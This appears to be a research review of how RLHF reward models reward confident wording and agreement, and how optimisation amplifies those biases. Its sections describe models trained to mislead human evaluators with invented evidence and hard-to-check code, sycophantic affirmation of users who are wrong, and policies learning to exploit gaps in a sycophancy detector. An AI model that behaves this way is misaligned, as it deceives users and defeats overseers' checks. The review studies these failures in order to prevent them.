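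adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − r_avg) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, r_avg is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 receives 4.6 if the policy states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 10%. An answer that scores −1 receives −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%. The policy therefore earns more reward by stating high confidence in above-average answers and low confidence in below-average ones.

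Both repairs reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and kept accuracy about the same or improved it. On school mathematics problems, the first repair cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But one repair relies on the preference labels and the other on the reward model's score, and neither uses the correct answers. So if persuasive detail raises a wrong answer's score above the average, the formula rewards the policy for stating high confidence in it.

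### The ordering test

Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 whether newer reward models still had this bias, using the same five reward models as in their study of writing styles. They begin with the ordering that they would expect from a sound reward model on a task it can do:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

The ordering allows a reward model to score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one. The model must not score a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one, and hedging a wrong answer must raise its score or leave it unchanged.

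The researchers wrote each answer in two versions, a direct one that began "The answer is" and a hedged one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four collections that cover school mathematics, academic subjects, general reasoning and factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

Each of the five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. The strongest model, Skywork's Llama version, chose the hedged wrong answer 0.7% of the time in mathematics and at most 10% of the time in the other collections. The one exception was on the factual questions, where the Allen Institute's model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

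Hedging the correct answer also made the reward models more likely to choose a wrong one. Fein and colleagues write that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, but their figures for individual models show that they mean percentage points. Adding the losses back to the reported accuracies gives an average fall from about 66% to 44%, so the reward models chose correctly about a third less often.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the reward models' preferences for stated confidence were related to correctness. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They then calculated how strongly that label correlated with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first when no label was present. A calibrated reward model would prefer "high" mainly on questions where it ranked the correct answer first, which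 would produce a strong correlation, but the highest correlation was only 0.35.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove both biases by subtracting a direction from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Such a direction is a pattern in those numbers that accompanies a feature, such as hedged wording, and subtracting it is meant to stop the feature from affecting the score. The table gives the loss from hedging before any correction, then the confidence-label correlations before and after removing the directions associated with the labels.

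| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Correlation before removal | Half-strength removal | Full removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
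| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for both Qwen-based models but made calibration much worse for both Llama-based ones. Fein and colleagues suggest that the label preferences of these better-calibrated models contained real information about correctness, and that removal discarded it along with the bias. Half-strength removal improved the Allen Institute's model and left Skywork's Llama version almost unchanged. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for all five models. A developer would therefore have to choose the strength separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

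Removing the direction for hedged wording worked more consistently. Afterward, no model deducted as much as two points on average for hedging a correct answer, and two scored the hedged version slightly higher. The removal also exposed a difference that the bias had hidden. On the academic questions, Skywork's Llama version had preferred the direct form of the correct answer about 99% of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer. After the removal, it preferred the direct form 65.4% of the time when it could identify the answer and 33.7% when it could not.

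A reward model might penalise hedges because they often accompany errors, even if no rater dislikes hedging. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models from 2023 on exam questions, answers with emphatic wording were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time. A grader that did not know the answer would do better by choosing the confident one. But this strategy stops working if training leads the policy to state its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones.

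### Persuasive detail and the dispute over Wen and colleagues

An answer can also mislead through its argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to evaluate a model's answers before and after preference-based training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read in full in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests.

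Training made the evaluators approve more answers, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also approved a larger share of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
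| Programming, the two easiest automated tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes in both reading conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they had not become careless. The model's arguments had become more convincing. The model had invented evidence before training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

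In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that bugs in the training code produced much of the effect. In their full account in ICLR Blogposts, they report that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. The policy received only the first 482 tokens, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Neither model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could improve little except how plausible the argument sounded. According to the critique, Wen explained that human judges in an earlier study also lacked access to the full story.

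Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they withheld the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, as it had in the original setup, so the missing text can't fully explain the reward hacking.

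The critique does not invalidate the human measurements, since evaluators did approve more wrong answers from the trained models. But it makes those measurements weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers would normally give the models the text they need. The reading result is closer to an extreme version of the previous section's checking example, one where the grader can check almost nothing. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

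### Do people simply prefer direct answers?

A reward model that favours direct answers has probably learned a real user preference when those answers are correct, because hedging a correct answer adds words and may lead the reader to check it unnecessarily. This explanation is less plausible when the answers are wrong. Few users would want an error stated directly if they knew it was an error, and a rater who chooses such an answer may not have noticed the mistake.

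An experiment could test whether raters choose direct answers because they like directness or because they miss errors. Raters would compare pairs of answers that differed only in whether they hedged, and half of the raters would know in advance which answers were correct. If the informed raters still chose direct wrong answers, that would support the developer's reply. If only the uninformed raters chose them, the apparent preference would come from missing the errors. The researchers could also ask all the raters again after they had acted on the answers, to see whether they still preferred directness. None of the studies above made this comparison.

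The evidence supports only part of the reply. The preference data show a mild dislike of hedges, which could be genuine but could also result from raters failing to notice errors in assertive text. In the capital-city game, people used hedges almost perfectly when they had points at stake, so hedges were useful to them, although they might still have preferred direct answers. Even a genuine preference would not justify a reward model that almost always scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged one.

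Scoring hedges generously would let a policy hack the reward another way, by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models that guards against this. The method counts phrases such as "possibly" and "looks like", permits more of them in longer captions and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one over the limit, so five excess hedges reduce the reward to about 61% of its original value. This discourages constant hedging, but because the penalty depends only on the number of hedges, it does not teach the policy which claims to hedge.

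## Why agreement scores well

A developer can train a reward model to ignore bold type and lose little, but can't do the same with agreement, because agreeing is often correct. "You're right" is a good answer to a user who writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but a mistake if the user writes that Sydney is. Judging the answer therefore requires checking it against both the prompt and the facts.

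A fixed bonus or penalty for agreement therefore cannot work. Let a be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it disagrees, and let u be 1 if the user is right and 0 if not. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the two:

r = w_a × a + w_u × u

Agreeing should score higher than disagreeing when the user is right and lower when the user is wrong, so w_a must be positive in the first case and negative in the second. Since no single weight can be both, the reward model has to distinguish the two cases, which takes knowledge of the subject.

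A reward model can learn to favour agreement even when raters always pick the correct answer. If most users in the preference data are right, agreement is a good predictor of correctness. Suppose users are right in 80% of the pairs. Raters will then pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will score it 1.39 points higher.

A user's opinion can also be evidence. Suppose an assistant gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B 30%, and the user suggests B. If users are right 80% of the time on such questions, the probability of B becomes

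(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

and the assistant should switch to B. If users are right only 60% of the time, the probability of B is 39%, and the assistant should stay with A. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that compares language models' shifts in belief with this kind of calculation. It presents an opinion as nobody's in particular, as a third party's or as the user's. If the user is no better informed than the third party, any extra shift towards the user's opinion looks like deference.

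### What raters' choices reward

The usual starting point for research on the role of preference data is Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public data set of crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with the formula

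P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer has more of the feature, and each α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score difference written as a sum over features. Because truthfulness is one of the features, the weight for matching the user's beliefs estimates how much agreement adds to an answer's score when GPT-4 rates the two answers as equally truthful.

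Answers were more likely to win if they matched the user's beliefs, and also if they were truthful. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, or a reward gap of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but it did not always come first when the researchers varied the analysis. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs the researchers had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

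The control for truthfulness depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 missed errors in some of the disagreeing answers, the formula would count part of the raters' preference for accuracy as a preference for agreement. The analysis also averages the effect over all users, whether they were right or wrong.

### Corrections against convincing agreement

In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to study cases where the user is mistaken. For each misconception, they compared an answer that agreed with the user against two corrections, one that only said the user was wrong and one that also explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored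 the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure overstates the reward for agreement itself. The bare corrections were short and gave no details, while each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a related reward model. The figure therefore also reflects detail, persuasive writing and heavy selection for reward. The 45% figure is a better guide because both answers include supporting arguments, although only the agreeing one was selected for high reward.

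Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. Their mistakes more likely came from failing to check a persuasive argument, as in the previous section, than from enjoying flattery.

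The researchers then sampled 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to agree and used a reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked an agreeing answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always favoured truthful answers still picked an agreeing answer about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the samples corrected the user. Selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy overall, and reduced it further when the researchers placed a short exchange before the conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers. So the reward model could detect some of the errors but gave them too little weight by default.

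### Who is right, and who is choosing

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated users who were right from users who were wrong in three data sets of human choices, including hh-rlhf. They used a language model to classify each user's claim as valid or invalid and to rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's classifications of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers in 92% of 299 test cases.

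The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

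Excluding ties, which were common, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, since raters often favoured agreement with users who were right. But a reward model can still learn from it to reward agreement whether or not the user is right, as in the 80% example above, a risk Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn about.

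Chatbot Arena is the most important exception. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, its voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in hh-rlhf. Chatbot Arena's voters are users judging answers in their own conversations, while the hh-rlhf crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The gap fits John Schulman's worry that people who state a belief in a prompt may favour answers that agree with it. The data sets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

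Preference data may not be where most sycophancy comes from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after the preference stage. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning followed the preference stage, when Olmo 3 trained on rewards that a program can check and its rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

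These results are weaker evidence about human raters than the paper's title suggests. Two of the three models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, were trained on preference pairs that no rater had judged. All three were trained with DPO or a variant, and none against a separate reward model. The study does show that a model's sycophancy is not by itself evidence that its reward favored sycophancy.

### Suggesting a right or a wrong answer

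Fein and colleagues tested reward models directly, using the same five models as in their tests of hedging. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user. Otherwise, a reward model might follow a wrong suggestion because it could not identify the correct answer, and deferring to the user could be reasonable. They then added either a correct or an incorrect suggestion to the user's message and checked whether the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

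A sound reward model would follow every right suggestion and no wrong ones.

| Reward model | Followed wrong suggestions | Followed right suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 |

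The Allen Institute's model and the small Skywork model distinguish right from wrong suggestions about equally well, but the Allen Institute's model agrees with both kinds much more often. It would therefore rank first on a test that used only right suggestions and fourth on one that used only wrong ones.

Each reward model had already ranked the correct answer first, so the right-hand suggestions should not have changed the top answer. Yet adding the correct answer to the prompt led Skywork's Llama version to favour a different one 10.7% of the time. Some reversals may come from questions that a reward model first got right by luck. This is most likely for the DeBERTa model, which scored close to chance on the researchers' mathematics questions in another test.

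Fein and colleagues tried to remove the agreement bias by subtracting a direction from the reward model's internal activations, the same method they had used to remove the bias against hedging. They could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing useful agreement or causing other losses. They conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful signals.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for agreement and one for correctness, and its internal directions for the two have a cosine of 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no overlap). Removing the agreement direction takes away the whole point for agreement, but also 0.6 of the point for correctness. A correct answer then leads a wrong one by only 0.4 points, so a wrong answer with a small advantage in length or style can score higher, even when the user suggested the correct one. Such an overlap is likely if most of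 the agreeing answers in the training data were also correct. Hedging was easier to remove because the added phrase was the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Approving of what the user did

Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check a reply against. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for protecting a user's self-image too much, by affirming the user or avoiding correction. A user who writes "I think I did something wrong" might get the reply "You did what was right for you", which flatters the user even though it contradicts them.

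One way to test for social sycophancy without a correct answer to compare against is to describe a conflict to a model twice, once from each side. If the model says the narrator was not at fault both times, at least one verdict is suspect. *When the market asks no price* cites an *ELEPHANT* test result in which models affirmed both sides in 48% of cases.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. On general advice questions, the models were 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions. The 49% figure appears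 to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of these three results. The rates for general advice and harmful actions count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved.

The Decoder describes an example from the study in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

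### The three experiments

Cheng and colleagues then measured how such answers affect people. A 2025 preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reported two experiments, and the 2026 version added a third. All participants were in the United States, and each saw only one kind of answer.

In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, participants read one of four Reddit disputes and imagined being the poster, whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed the poster or agreed with those readers. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

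In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming version on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality | Would use again |
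|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The researchers measured willingness to repair by combining three items, on apologising, making things better and changing one's own behaviour. They also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. The letters are closer to behaviour than the scales are, but the study did not observe any real attempts to reconcile.

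The preference for affirmation is modest. In the live chat, the affirming assistant's quality rating was 9% higher, which implies a rating of about 5 out of 7 for the disapproving assistant. Working roughly from the confidence interval, and assuming normally distributed ratings and equal groups, a random rating of the affirming assistant would beat a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. If raters chose between answers at that rate, the gap in a reward model would be 0.36. Shapira and colleagues analyse when training amplifies such a gap, as the next section explains.

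The study had no neutral condition, so its results could reflect a liking for affirmation or a dislike of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes such a condition hard to construct. The instructions for the live chat also fixed the assistant's verdict before participants told their stories, so some of those who received disapproval may have been in the right.

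### Did participants want validation?

On one reading, these participants wanted validation and rated the assistant accordingly. They knew their own conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, so low ratings for an assistant that condemned them may have been fair. Some people also want support after a quarrel rather than a verdict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validating answers when users showed little openness to disagreement, as one would expect if people ask for what they want. A reward model that scores validation highly would then have learned a real user preference.

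However, participants described the affirming assistant as "objective", "fair" and "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as participants who had talked to the disapproving one. People who only want comfort don't need to think the assistant is impartial. If someone wants an outside opinion and mistakes flattery for one, their high rating doesn't show that they got what they wanted.

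The wording of the answers makes it easy to mistake approval for analysis. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply expresses approval in an academic tone, without ever stating that the user was right.

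Participants gave their ratings before learning that the assistant's stance had been assigned. Asking for the ratings again afterwards would have helped separate the two readings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they did not test this. A lower second rating would also raise the question of which rating should count, which is part of the general problem of inferring what people want from what they choose.

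The other person in these conflicts doesn't rate the replies, and the affirming replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. Even if a user still wanted validation after careful thought, that would not be enough to show that the advice was good.

### Warmth and tact

People can reasonably want an assistant to be kind. *Characterizing the spiral*, which examines delusions associated with chatbots, notes that people in mental health settings experience validating, kind exchanges as positive. It also warns that feeling understood can make a person less critical, whatever the assistant is validating. But an assistant can be kind without agreeing, for example by acknowledging that a quarrel was painful and still telling the user to apologise.

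The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this distinction. The verdict affected whether participants felt in the right, whether they wanted to repair the relationship, how they rated the response's quality, and whether they intended to return, while a warm tone had no significant effect on any of these.

Some measures define sycophancy differently. In the *ELEPHANT* tests, as Yang and colleagues describe them, a judge model flags answers that offer emotional validation or avoid direct guidance. Good friends do both at times. The tests allow for this by comparing models with people, but Cheng and colleagues took the human answers to the same advice questions from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. Those answers may be blunter than a friend's. A high score can therefore come partly from tact that users would still want after reflection.

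Warmth may be harder to separate from agreement during training than in a single reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and others that training models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In their own experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with a judge model whose grading criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and decreased it in others.

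## How optimisation amplifies a small bias

If raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 62% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores that answer 0.5 points higher than the alternative. The trained policy may then agree with users 41% or 98% of the time, depending on the optimisation pressure and how often the base policy agreed. Shapira and colleagues derive this relationship from the exact solution given earlier, in which training multiplies the probability of each of the base policy's answers by e^(βr) and divides by Z(x).

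### How the share of agreeing answers grows

Let g(x, y) measure some behaviour of answer y to prompt x. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the average of g by

(average of g under π_β) − (average of g under π_base) = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers, and it is positive when answers with a high g tend to have a high weight e^(βr). Since Z(x) is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. The behaviour itself doesn't have to earn the reward. If the base policy's agreeing answers are longer, a reward model that rewards length but not agreement will still make the policy agree more often.

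When g is either 1 or 0, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of base answers that agree, m₁ the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight of the others:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x), where Z(x) = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀

Suppose that 30% of base answers agree with the user and that agreement always adds 0.5 points to an answer's score. If the two groups otherwise have the same distribution of scores, m₁ is e^(0.5β) times m₀, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by that factor. The odds start at 3 to 7. At β = 4 the factor is 7.4, which gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance of agreement. The table includes other starting points.

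| Share of base answers that agree | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 99.3% |

With a base share of 50% and β = 1, the policy agrees exactly as often as raters chose agreement. If β is larger, it agrees more often than they did. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the limiting case where developers drop the KL penalty. All the probability then goes to the single highest-scoring answer, and the 38% of choices that went against agreement have no effect on the policy.

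The top row does not change because optimisation has nothing to multiply. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy effectively avoids amplification if it is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The 1% row suggests that this protection holds only under moderate optimisation pressure. In practice, the policy has some further protection because training can only reward answers that it writes, and it may never write a very rare one.

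Much smaller gaps also matter when optimisation pressure is high. In the earlier example of raters under strain, a shift from 50% to 53% in their choices produced a gap of 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that such a shift would pass through the reward model into the policy's odds. Under the formula, a policy that started at 50% would reach 62% at β = 4 and 77% at β = 10.

### When a few answers decide the direction

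Under weak pressure, the change in share is approximately β × p(1 − p) × (the gap between the groups' average rewards). For the 30% example at β = 0.1, the formula gives a change of 1.05 percentage points, and the exact figure is 1.06. The average gap is therefore a good guide to how training first changes the share.

Average reward is a poorer guide to where training ends up, because e^(βr) gives more and more weight to the highest scores as β grows. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.03, and its share rises from a base of 30% to 49% at β = 1. At β = 4, however, the few corrections that score 3 get most of the weight, and agreement falls to 1.4%.

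Even if a reward model scores corrections higher than flattering answers on average, it may give a few flattering answers extremely high scores. A developer who checks only the averages would not foresee the problem.

### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N has its own exact formula. Let U(y) be the probability that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher than y. An answer at the 90th percentile of reward has U = 0.9. Then

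(average of g under best-of-N) − (average of g under π_base) = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The system returns the top-ranked answer, however small its lead. With N = 2 and a base share of 30%, both draws agree with the user 9% of the time, and exactly one does 42% of the time. If the agreeing answer wins 64% of those mixed pairs, the system returns an agreeing answer 36% of the time. If it wins all of them, even by tiny margins, the figure is 51%.

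As N grows, U^(N−1) falls towards zero for all but the top-ranked answers. Best-of-N is therefore as sensitive to a few extreme scores as training at a high β.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The formulas so far take the reward as given. To trace it back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Comparisons between two agreeing answers say nothing about how the groups should score relative to each other. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias statistic for a prompt is

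B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals the average reward gap. B can be positive both for a user who supports a policy and for one who opposes it, so it does not measure a leaning towards one side of a debate.

A majority of raters favouring agreement is not enough to make B positive. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are mild and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% endorse something dangerous and win 1%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But a 60% win rate adds only 0.41 on the log scale, and a 1% win rate subtracts 4.6:

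B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09

The average reward gap is negative, so very weak optimisation reduces agreement. But if all the corrections score equally, the same scores raise agreement from 30% to 37% at β = 1. By then the policy has almost stopped giving the dangerous answers, which had pulled the average down, and gives the mild ones more often.

Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the learned reward gap can then have the opposite sign from B. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is +0.32 and the gap is −0.07. They also prove that if all the probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are off by ε on average, the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of three percentage points, this bound guarantees a positive gap only if B exceeds 0.33.

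Besides the reasons in the previous section, B might be positive because a rater shares the user's misconception and picks the answer they believe. That should happen most often when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than independent labelling, but they did not test it. The Chatbot Arena results described earlier are consistent with the conjecture, but a proper test would have both prompt writers and other people judge the same answers.

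### How common positive gaps are

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in existing reward models using general-knowledge questions in which the user either suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the assistant's first reply ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to correct any mistake. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

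The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant, and it was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones.

Some of this gap may come from style. An instruction to support the user probably produces warmer and more assertive answers, and the comparison did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy, such as one where the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue.

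The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. Some agreement between the gap and the selected answers was likely, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure one and select the other. But the result does show that a gap measured on one model's deliberately constructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers.

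A PPO-trained version of that second model was also more sycophantic than the original. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers used a public model instead of training one themselves on the rewards they had measured.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, whether preference-based training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the bias in the comparisons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, interprets the paper the same way. On most prompts, the average reward favoured correction, which fits the earlier finding that selection with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy overall.

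An overall agreement rate can hide a large change. Suppose the gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. At β = 4, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to 5.5% on the second. The overall rate is still 30%, so a developer who tracked only that number would conclude that training had no effect.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

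Shapira and colleagues also ask how to stop the increase while changing as little else as possible. Among all policies that agree with a user's false belief no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one, and subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers produces it:

corrected reward = r − λ for answers that agree with a false belief, and r otherwise

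λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if that is negative

In the 30% example, λ is 0.5 at every β, which cancels the bonus and keeps agreement at 30%. The penalty does not change the relative odds of any two agreeing answers, or of any two corrections, so training can still improve the quality of both kinds of answer. The penalty does not reduce sycophancy below the base policy's level.

A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single λ that holds the *average* rate of agreement at the base level. This is a weaker guarantee. In the example with gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, the average has barely moved, so the single penalty would be close to zero and the policy would still agree about three-quarters of the time on the first group of prompts.

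Both versions depend on a detector that recognises agreement, and on knowing which prompts contain a false belief. The detector could be a judge model, a small classifier or a linear probe, which reads a property from a model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues have not tried their own penalty in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a probe's agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

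Small errors in the detector can undo the correction. Suppose it misses one agreeing answer in ten, all of them in a soft style such as "your instinct makes a lot of sense". The penalty cancels the 0.5 bonus for the other nine, but the soft answers keep it. In the 30% example, those answers grow from 3% of the output to 19% at β = 4, and to 82% at β = 10. The policy would have learned to exploit the detector instead of the reward model. Shapira and colleagues warn of this risk, since people often only imply a stance, and a soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality.

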